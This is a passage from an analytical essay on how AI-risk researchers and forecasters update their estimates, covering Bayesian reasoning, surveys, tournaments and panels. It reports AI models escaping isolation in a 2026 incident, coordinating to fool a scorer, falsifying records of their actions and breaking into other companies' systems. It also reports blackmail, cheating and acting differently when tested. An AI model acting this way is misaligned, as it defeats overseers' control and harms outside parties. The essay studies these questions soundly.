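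Another optimistic argument relies on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model too weak to take over the world should also be too weak to hide a wish to do so, and by late 2025 nobody had caught one planning it. One sceptic compared this to chess programs, which start steering towards good endgames only once they are strong enough to recognise them. Another objected that the same argument would show that no future AI will do anything that present AI doesn't. These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. If dangerous goals develop gradually, some models should have them before they can conceal them well, so a complete absence of clumsy examples would be some evidence against such goals.

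In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, or those of an ordinary person. But he thinks that only clumsy examples of misalignment have appeared so far, not the hard cases. He therefore accepts the optimists' observation but disputes how strongly it supports their view.

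He gives three reasons. People can still read and judge what a model has done, but they won't be able to once models do things that people can't follow. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad intentions or behaved like villains from fiction about AI. He expects more capable models to imitate a real superintelligence instead, and a misaligned model that did so would hide much better. Finally, developers had done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a system for gathering money and influence.

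Hubinger had put numbers on these worries in early 2024, with a chance of catastrophe for each of three routes:

- 5–10% that a model trained only to predict text becomes misaligned by itself;
- 10–15% that later training by reward picks out a misaligned character;
- 20–25% that a great deal of training on long tasks produces a system with goals of its own.

By November 2025 he had cut the first to 1–5%, because training on prediction alone had kept producing predictors with no goals of their own, even at much larger scales. That implies a ratio between 2 and 5. He gave no new figures for the other two and said that the last still worried him most. If the ranges are simply added, which is crude because the routes may overlap, his total would fall only from 35–50% to 31–45%. He greatly revised the claim that the evidence bore on, but that claim was the smallest part of his case. He had also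 argued in 2023 that this part was likely to be easy, so the evidence weakened his case less than it would have weakened the case of someone who had relied on that part.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay disagreed that the hard parts remain untested, arguing that people have now built highly intelligent systems and seen that intelligence "doesn't always look like ruthless optimization". That is fair evidence against anyone who thought it always would, but weaker evidence against Hubinger, who expects the ruthlessness to come from a kind of training that these systems had barely received.

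*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* makes a narrower claim that may survive his objections. Its author thinks that people around MIRI doubted anyone could build economically transformative AI without also giving it dangerous abilities, and that language models are substantial evidence that this is possible. The first AI to change the economy may be "really dumb" in many ways, giving people time to use it for alignment research. The author still considers a 50% chance of doom reasonable, because most of the danger was always expected to come from later systems. On this account, using AI to help with alignment looks more promising, but the estimate of what happens if that fails barely changes.

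### The charge that the theory cannot lose

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes its three parts: the basic case for danger, a story about how a disaster might happen, and what to do now. The book became a bestseller, and its admirers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some readers who work on the problem liked it less. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* objects to the book's comparison of AI safety researchers with alchemists, because the research doesn't appear to have failed consistently, as alchemy did.

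The objection most relevant to evidence came from Barnett, who also criticised MIRI on value specification, and his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory about future superintelligence deserves belief only if it also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and that the book's theory makes none. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

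Bayes' rule separates the starting odds of a belief from the strength of new evidence. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio near 1 and are almost no evidence of kindness. People trust the colleague because they already knew that poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nearly all the goals training could produce are bad for people, while Barnett and colleagues think training shapes goals quite closely, much as an upbringing does. Their underlying disagreement is about the starting odds, and friendly chatbots can't settle it if both theories predict them.

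In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list bad conduct by AI models as evidence, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts and extreme flattery. They write that we should expect such conduct if AI systems have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is a recognisably human vice. Both can be right, because a likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses. The list is strong evidence against the view that making AI nice is easy, but weak evidence for alien drives over human ones. One commenter thought it didn't matter whether the drives were alien, since a person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous with superhuman abilities.

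Other readers defended the book's method. They said that arguments about a future system can be sound without experiments, and that there are reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from very capable models. That is true, but if a theory predicts that weak models will behave well, their good behaviour neither weakens nor strengthens the case for it. That case then rests on the theory's starting argument alone, and people who find the argument unconvincing are entitled to keep their current view until stronger systems arrive.

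Barnett and colleagues rely on evidence with a similar weakness. They point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found problems and patched them. Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted this too, since their claim that we get only one chance applies only once an AI is able to kill everyone. Success before that point therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for what happens after it. Evidence about the transition itself would count. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is hard to switch off but unable to conquer the world, as Microsoft is now. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the appendix that dragons who grow up slowly still roast their owners once they are grown. Smooth progress supports the prediction of a middle period, but doesn't show that what people learn during it will still apply afterwards.

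### Misbehaviour and models that recognise tests

If an observation would lower someone's estimate of danger, its absence must raise that estimate. This follows from the rule, because someone's expected estimate after an observation must equal their estimate before it. In the second row of the table, good behaviour lowers the estimate of danger from 45% to 30%. Bad behaviour would have raised it to 89%, because it had a 50% chance in a dangerous world and a 5% chance in a safe one, a ratio of 10. The fall and the rise can differ in size because good behaviour was the likelier result, at about 75%, so the smaller change balances the larger one once each is weighted by its probability.

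Tests of AI models complicate this, since models increasingly notice when they are in one. Hubinger saw signs of this in 2025. Suppose a safe model behaves well in 95% of tests, while a dangerous one does so in 20% of tests that it takes for real life and 95% of those it recognises. The evidence then weakens as follows:

| Share of tests recognised | Ratio for safety after good behaviour | Ratio for danger after bad behaviour |
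|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 16 |
| Half | 1.65 | 8.5 |
| Four in five | 1.19 | 4 |

Passing such tests soon becomes very weak evidence that a model is safe, but failing one is still some evidence that it isn't. So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably and consistently discount friendliness while taking blackmail seriously. But a safe model that recognises a test can also behave badly, because it may treat an obviously contrived scene as fiction and play the villain. If safe models misbehave in 20% of tests rather than 5%, the ratio of 16 in the top row drops to 4. The best evidence would come from conduct in real use, or in tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use.

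### The Hugging Face incident

Serious evidence against the winter's optimism appeared within months. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" about AI agents that take dangerous actions "no human directed".

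Platformer, a technology newsletter, described the attack in *A big week for AI denialism* as the first publicly known one that autonomous AI agents had designed and successfully carried out, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters it was "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). But an unprecedented event is not necessarily improbable, and people differed considerably on how much they should have expected this one.

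One of the outside investigators, who worked on a joint inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, had expected something far milder and afterwards listed five mistakes:

- A few agents seemed to have escaped separately. In fact about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and 700 worked together on the attack.
- Reports that agents had left each other notes sounded garbled, but there were tens of thousands of messages and files.
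- Most of the attackers were not after the answers to their test. They wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored it.
- Agents often helped one another at some cost to their own task.
- Some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

The investigator judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The list also shows a practical difficulty with likelihood ratios, which is that the ratio depends on how much detail goes into the observation. "A model cheated on a test" was nearly certain whether or not alignment is hard, but hundreds of agents cooperating against their instructions and tampering with the evidence is much less likely if alignment is going well. People who updated on the first announcements in July therefore had to update again in August.

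Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had reached his conclusion in July. *The Hugging Face Incident* lists mitigating facts, such as that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, but still calls the event a textbook case of misalignment. Alexander saw the attack as the natural result of two well-known facts, that AI models had been cheating on tests for years and that they had recently become expert hackers. He also cited a prediction from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he helped write. Critics of the older arguments had said that language models merely imitate people and have no goals, and *AI 2027* answered that training models to complete tasks would bring back goals and their dangers. This prediction concerned systems well short of superintelligence, as Barnett and colleagues had asked, but it came from allies of the book's authors and not from the book.

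The incident doesn't separate the two camps as cleanly as Alexander might like. Barnett and colleagues had themselves named reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible future risks from AI, and the incident was an enormous case of it. They expected developers to patch such behaviour, so the next few generations of models should provide better evidence. It would favour Barnett if the behaviour becomes rarer even where models have no sign that anyone is watching, and Hubinger if the behaviour only becomes harder to find.

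In a second post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander said he found it hard "to inhabit the worldview of people who updated". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that this was the first security incident he felt viscerally, and Alexander thought that someone who had read the literature on AI risk should have seen it coming. But an event can be informative even if it was foreseen. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and that such an attack has a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 45% chance if it isn't. That person would give an attack about a 68% chance overall, and should still raise their estimate of the danger to 67% when one occurs. Only people who thought the attack about equally likely either way, or who were already nearly certain of the danger, have no reason to change their estimate.

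Alexander was more persuasive against the economist Tyler Cowen, who took comfort from how little harm this first incident had done. Alexander replied that a hurricane's first cloud may bring only light rain, and nobody concludes from this that the hurricane will be mild. The first case of a growing danger is likely to be small however bad the danger becomes, so its mildness has a likelihood ratio near 1.

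Others thought that people alarmed by the incident were reading too much into it. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares it to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He adds that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent early, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. The crash-test comparison has some force, because removing safeguards makes bad behaviour likelier in a safe world as well as in a dangerous one, which lowers the likelihood ratio. But the ratio probably stays above 1, because the AI also left its test environment and entered somebody else's systems, which the comparison doesn't account for.

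The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who takes AI risk seriously, also warned against concluding too much from the incident. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the incident couldn't show that such training fails, but it would still be evidence about what models are inclined to do without that training.

Dalrymple's estimate and Garriga-Alonso's argument both date from before the incident, so we can't tell from them whether either author applies the rule in both directions. Someone in their position who starts at 6% should move to about 11% if they think the incident is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and to 24% if they think it is five times as likely. Garriga-Alonso's argument allows for such events because it assumes that people will fail many times and learn from it, which makes the speed of learning important. Hugging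 Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and Alexander notes that OpenAI seems to have realised only several days later that its own models were responsible.

If people respond well to an incident, it can also raise the estimate of how dangerous the technology is while lowering the estimated probability of disaster. Robins raised his probability that people could identify and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because the warnings had come gradually and companies and officials were paying attention. He went too far in saying that the year had disproved a sudden jump, since one could still happen. Alexander also thought the chance of survival had risen by a few percentage points that month, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for international work on ways to pace AI development. A single probability of disaster combines judgments about how dangerous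 the technology is and how well people will respond, so it can stay the same even when someone has revised both.

The same test applies to sceptical arguments. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the absence of runaway self-improvement or strategic misalignment over sixty years "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism". He was right that missing evidence counts against a theory that predicted it, but most of those sixty years provide no such evidence. No computer of 1965 or 1995 could have redesigned itself into a superintelligence, whether or not a later one will, so those decades have a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the last few years, when machines might conceivably have shown these signs, should affect the belief. El Louadi also listed autonomous strategic awareness among the things that nobody had observed. That was defensible in November 2025, but it is hard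 to maintain after a summer in which agents organised themselves to deceive a scorer. By his own rule, the update should now be away from scepticism.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander makes a similar criticism of the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to Alexander, Pinker has found it implausible at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019 that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. If that is accurate, Pinker's forecast has failed several times, and each failure should have lowered his confidence in it.

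*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) treats the year's events as support for the book's position. It recounts agents breaking loose inside OpenAI from May onwards and a similar incident at Anthropic, and stresses that the truth about OpenAI turned out much worse than its first announcements implied. Some readers came to agree. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by a reader who had found Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers intellectually convincing and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book, but to whom the danger did not feel real until the incident. Part of that change may be a proper update and part may be the vividness of an actual event, and the reader is probably not well placed to say how much is each.

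By the autumn several people had given high figures. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Soares also claimed in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker version of the book's thesis, a chance of extinction of at least 10% in a rush to superintelligence, had gone mainstream among AI researchers. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Shlegeris as giving about a 20% chance that misalignment ends normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Comparing these figures with the same people's older ones, or with Dalrymple's, would not show whose views had changed,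 because they cover different events over different periods. Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade could be higher or lower than the one he would have given in 2024, when he was estimating the chance of catastrophes at any date.

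## Measuring whether AI risk researchers have changed their views

There are four main ways to measure whether people have changed their minds about AI risk, and each leaves something out:

- Repeated surveys put the same questions to a field every few years. They reach many people, but mostly different people each time.
- Panels go back to the same people, so they can detect an actual change of mind. They are usually small, and members drop out.
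- Scored forecasts compare predictions with what happened. They can't yet cover events that lie decades away.
- Dated public statements often come with reasons. But only some people publish them, and someone who has changed their mind has more to write about than someone who hasn't.

Changes in public statements can also reflect both new evidence and new methods. The *AI 2027* forecasters regularly republish their dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates and a better model, so part of the shift may come from the model, as with Robins's estimate.

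### How a field can shift while nobody changes their mind

Suppose 40 researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Over the next five years, 60 more people join the field, all of whom say 5%, and nobody changes their mind. The average falls from 20% to 11%. The median, the middle answer when all are ranked, falls to 5%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the typical expert is much less worried than before. Conversely, if the original 40 all drop to 5% and the newcomers say 30%, the average stays at 20% even though every original researcher has changed their mind.

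Two surveys suggest that individual AI researchers may change their forecasts even when the field's overall forecast barely moves. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports how a new group answered a similar question in 2019. The new group gave a 50% chance by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 group when recalculated with the same method. Zhang and colleagues also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their old answers. This smaller group's forecast for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

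With so few people, the 14-year move could easily be chance. The new group also had an easier milestone to forecast, since machines only had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should arrive sooner, so the wording may explain part of the field's apparent stability. Still, the only people whose views could be compared over time had moved away from the earlier dates that the field would adopt four years later.

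Estimates of danger depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, and the researchers' was 5%. In February 2026, 59 guests at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25%, and one critic pointed out that the organisers had largely invited people who already shared a set of views. If a survey's second round included a few more people from such groups, its results would appear to show a large change of opinion even though no one had changed their mind.

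### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the longest series of surveys, asking almost identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered six venues and the 2022 survey only two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

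The direction of the change is more trustworthy than any of the forecast years, which depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others had to give the chance for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Answers to a similar-sounding question, about the automation of all occupations, put the date at 2116. The wording can't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, since AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both years. Even the wording that produced later dates gave a nearer date in 2023 than the two together had given in 2022.

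*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether forecasters have responded to evidence, because they have long tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead. If this were only habit, the distance would stay constant. In these surveys it shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, so habit alone doesn't explain the change, but the latest figure is within the usual range and habit could now keep it there. Another survey round would help, and AI Impacts carried one out in 2024, though in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon".

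Estimates of extinction risk hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. In both years, AI Impacts asked two versions of the question, one about AI advances in general and one about people's inability to control AI. The medians were 5% and 10%, respectively, in both years, and neither mean changed by much more than a percentage point. AI Impacts also asked how likely various long-run outcomes were. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed the same.

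A stable median of 5% may be weak evidence that respondents kept a considered view. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so some of them may have used the number just to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. People whose answers depend that much on the question probably don't have a precise belief that evidence could move by a few points.

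### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four stages rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants reason to persuade others and to listen to them.

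The AI experts and superforecasters persuaded each other very little. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts. Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks. For each, the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

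| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it came in 2025. That result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The ratios for all four results multiply to about 65, but the results were far from independent.

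The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament's short-run questions. Both were too hopeful about green technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change.

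The tournament's designers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. This is a fairly crude test for AI, because the accuracy score also covered questions on bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Even so, the result means that the superforecasters' poor forecasts about the olympiad can't be used to argue that they are wrong about extinction.

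### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. The superforecasters had spent a few months on it alongside many other questions. The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with a much smaller and more intense project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together.

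The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them. The sceptics read a long set of essays on the case for concern. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

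At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, they gave 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's median odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. News events accounted for a good deal of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because officials and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered theirs.

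Lack of effort or understanding is therefore a poor explanation. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming: the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, while the concerned participants would become less worried if it was no. On average, though, learning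 the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Even a good crux usually resolves in the less informative way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, the estimate drops to 6%. If it doesn't, which is more likely, the estimate rises only to 30%. On this evidence, about 95% of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

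Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a range of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large animals when humans, a cleverer species, reached their continents. Both are premises in the sense used here, though neither is specifically about AI. One of the strongest cruxes in each group was whether the participant's own peers would change their minds, which could reflect social pressure or a sensible trust in other people's judgement.

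### Following the same people

The institute now runs a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys can show which participants have changed their views if the institute asks them the same question more than once.

In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. It repeated the question for the first time nine months later, in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose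 from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all the participants whom the institute matched, 74% stayed within one point of their old forecast, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

These were real changes of mind about impact, not dates. The same report gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century, but the institute had not asked that question before. The institute also does not say in the report which events changed people's views on impact.

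The AGI question also asks, somewhat awkwardly, when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, because the institute can score answers to that. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the institute reported answers to an earlier question as beliefs about AI progress, when they were partly beliefs about the panel's own accuracy. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

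### Dates moved more than estimates of danger

Put side by side, the repeated measurements look like this:

| Who answered | Dates or impact | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023, mostly different people | 2060 to 2047 | Medians unchanged at 5% and 10% |
| The same 49 AI researchers, 2016 and 2019 | 2062 to 2076 | No matched result |
| The same 22 people, April and May 2023 | No comparable result | Concerned 25% to 20%, sceptics 0.10% to 0.12% |
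| The same 264 panellists, 2025 and 2026 | Impact up 0.20 (experts) and 0.39 (superforecasters) | Not asked twice |

The data are too limited to conclude that people update on capability but refuse to update on risk. No fixed group in the table answered both kinds of question twice. AI Impacts repeated both kinds, but mostly with different people, and the 49 researchers who moved their forecast dates by 14 years were too few to rule out chance.

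AI timelines and risk estimates don't have to move together. The extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated had no deadline, and a catastrophe isn't more likely just because it would come sooner. Faster progress does affect risk indirectly, because it leaves people less time to prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. If someone accepts those figures and counts all progress as either slow or rapid, raising their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 5.2%. That change would probably be undetectable in a survey where most people answer in round numbers.

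The same event can also affect timelines and risk estimates differently. GPT-4 came out in the year when AI researchers moved their forecast dates sharply earlier, and the response to it led some of the concerned participants to lower their estimates of catastrophe.

### Who was slower on capability

Among the groups whose forecasts have been scored, the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated near-term AI progress the most. The experts in the tournament also underestimated it, but by less. AI researchers in general barely changed their predicted dates between 2016 and 2022.

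People who are alarmed about AI risk have the best forecasting record so far, though there is little evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. But half of them also expected human-level AI by 2030, which nobody can score yet. And anyone who always expects fast progress will do well on a test like this during a period of fast progress.

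The superforecasters initially assumed that things change slowly. That assumption failed, and they have since revised their views on AI capability more than the experts, whose earlier forecasts were less wrong. They raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did, and by spring 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

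Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5-hour tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the growth they expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

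None of these studies scored, as a group, the people who say that language models will soon stop improving. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were sceptical about catastrophe, and nearly all of the disagreement there would have remained even if everyone had agreed on what AI could do. The only evidence about people who predict a plateau is dated statements like those Alexander attributes to Pinker, which can show that a person was repeatedly wrong but not how common the mistake was.

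### What a probability leaves out

A researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe can stay the same even when the premises behind it have changed completely. Suppose someone thinks a sudden jump in capability is 50% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% with a jump and 10% without one. Their overall estimate is 25%. Years later they think a jump is only 10% likely, but they now consider gradual progress dangerous too and put the risk without a jump at 23%. Their overall estimate is still about 25%. A panel survey of overall estimates would show no change, although this person has largely given up the premise of a sudden jump, which Bostrom's original argument depended on. Christiano and Grace changed their views in roughly this way.

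Only one premise has anything like a repeated measurement. In all three of its surveys, AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 41–60% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median estimate of the chance of such explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was 20% each time. So AI researchers appear to expect human-level AI much sooner than they used to, without having changed their view of what happens next. But the respondents were mostly different people in each survey, and an answer that covers 20 percentage points can hide large changes in opinion.

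The only measurement of researchers' views on power-seeking is from 2023, when AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. This result shows that the premise was contested among AI researchers in 2023, but not whether it had gained or lost support.

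Koçak and colleagues note that their analysis of podcast interviews and the 2023 collaboration both suggest that disagreements are more about causes and forecasts than about morals. A panel could ask about those directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked about the risk under slow and rapid progress separately. If it asks the same people again, and also asks how likely they think rapid progress is, it can tell whether someone has changed their mind about how fast AI will progress or about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

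## How quickly scientists in other fields change their minds

A drop from 25% to 20% after eight weeks of argument looks small, but whether it is slow depends on how scientists in other fields respond when evidence goes against them. The saying that science advances one funeral at a time is the usual short form of a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who helped found quantum theory. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, rather than being convinced, and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

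If Planck was right, individual scientists hardly ever revise their premises, and a field changes mainly as new scientists replace old ones. AI safety would then be no worse than physics at revising its assumptions.

### Age, and the deaths of star scientists

Planck's remark suggests that older scientists should be slower than younger ones to accept a new theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 by studying how scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, cite that study and two from the 1990s, and report that tests of the idea have found little support for it. They suspect that revolutions are a poor test, because a theory as good as Darwin's soon becomes very hard to ignore. Established scientists may be better able to delay change in everyday research, where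 no single discovery settles the matter.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore studied biomedicine. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They took each scientist's papers from the last five years of life and used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same narrow topic. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. For one paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, on how yeast forms spores, it found 72 related articles. They treated each such cluster as a subfield.

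Subfields grow and fade anyway, so a change after a death proves little without a comparison. Azoulay and colleagues matched the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. The papers used for each match came from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars were within five years of each other in age. Before the deaths, both sets of subfields followed similar trends.

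After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published far less in the subfield, while everyone else published more. In the 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. Most of the growth came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's old rivals. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

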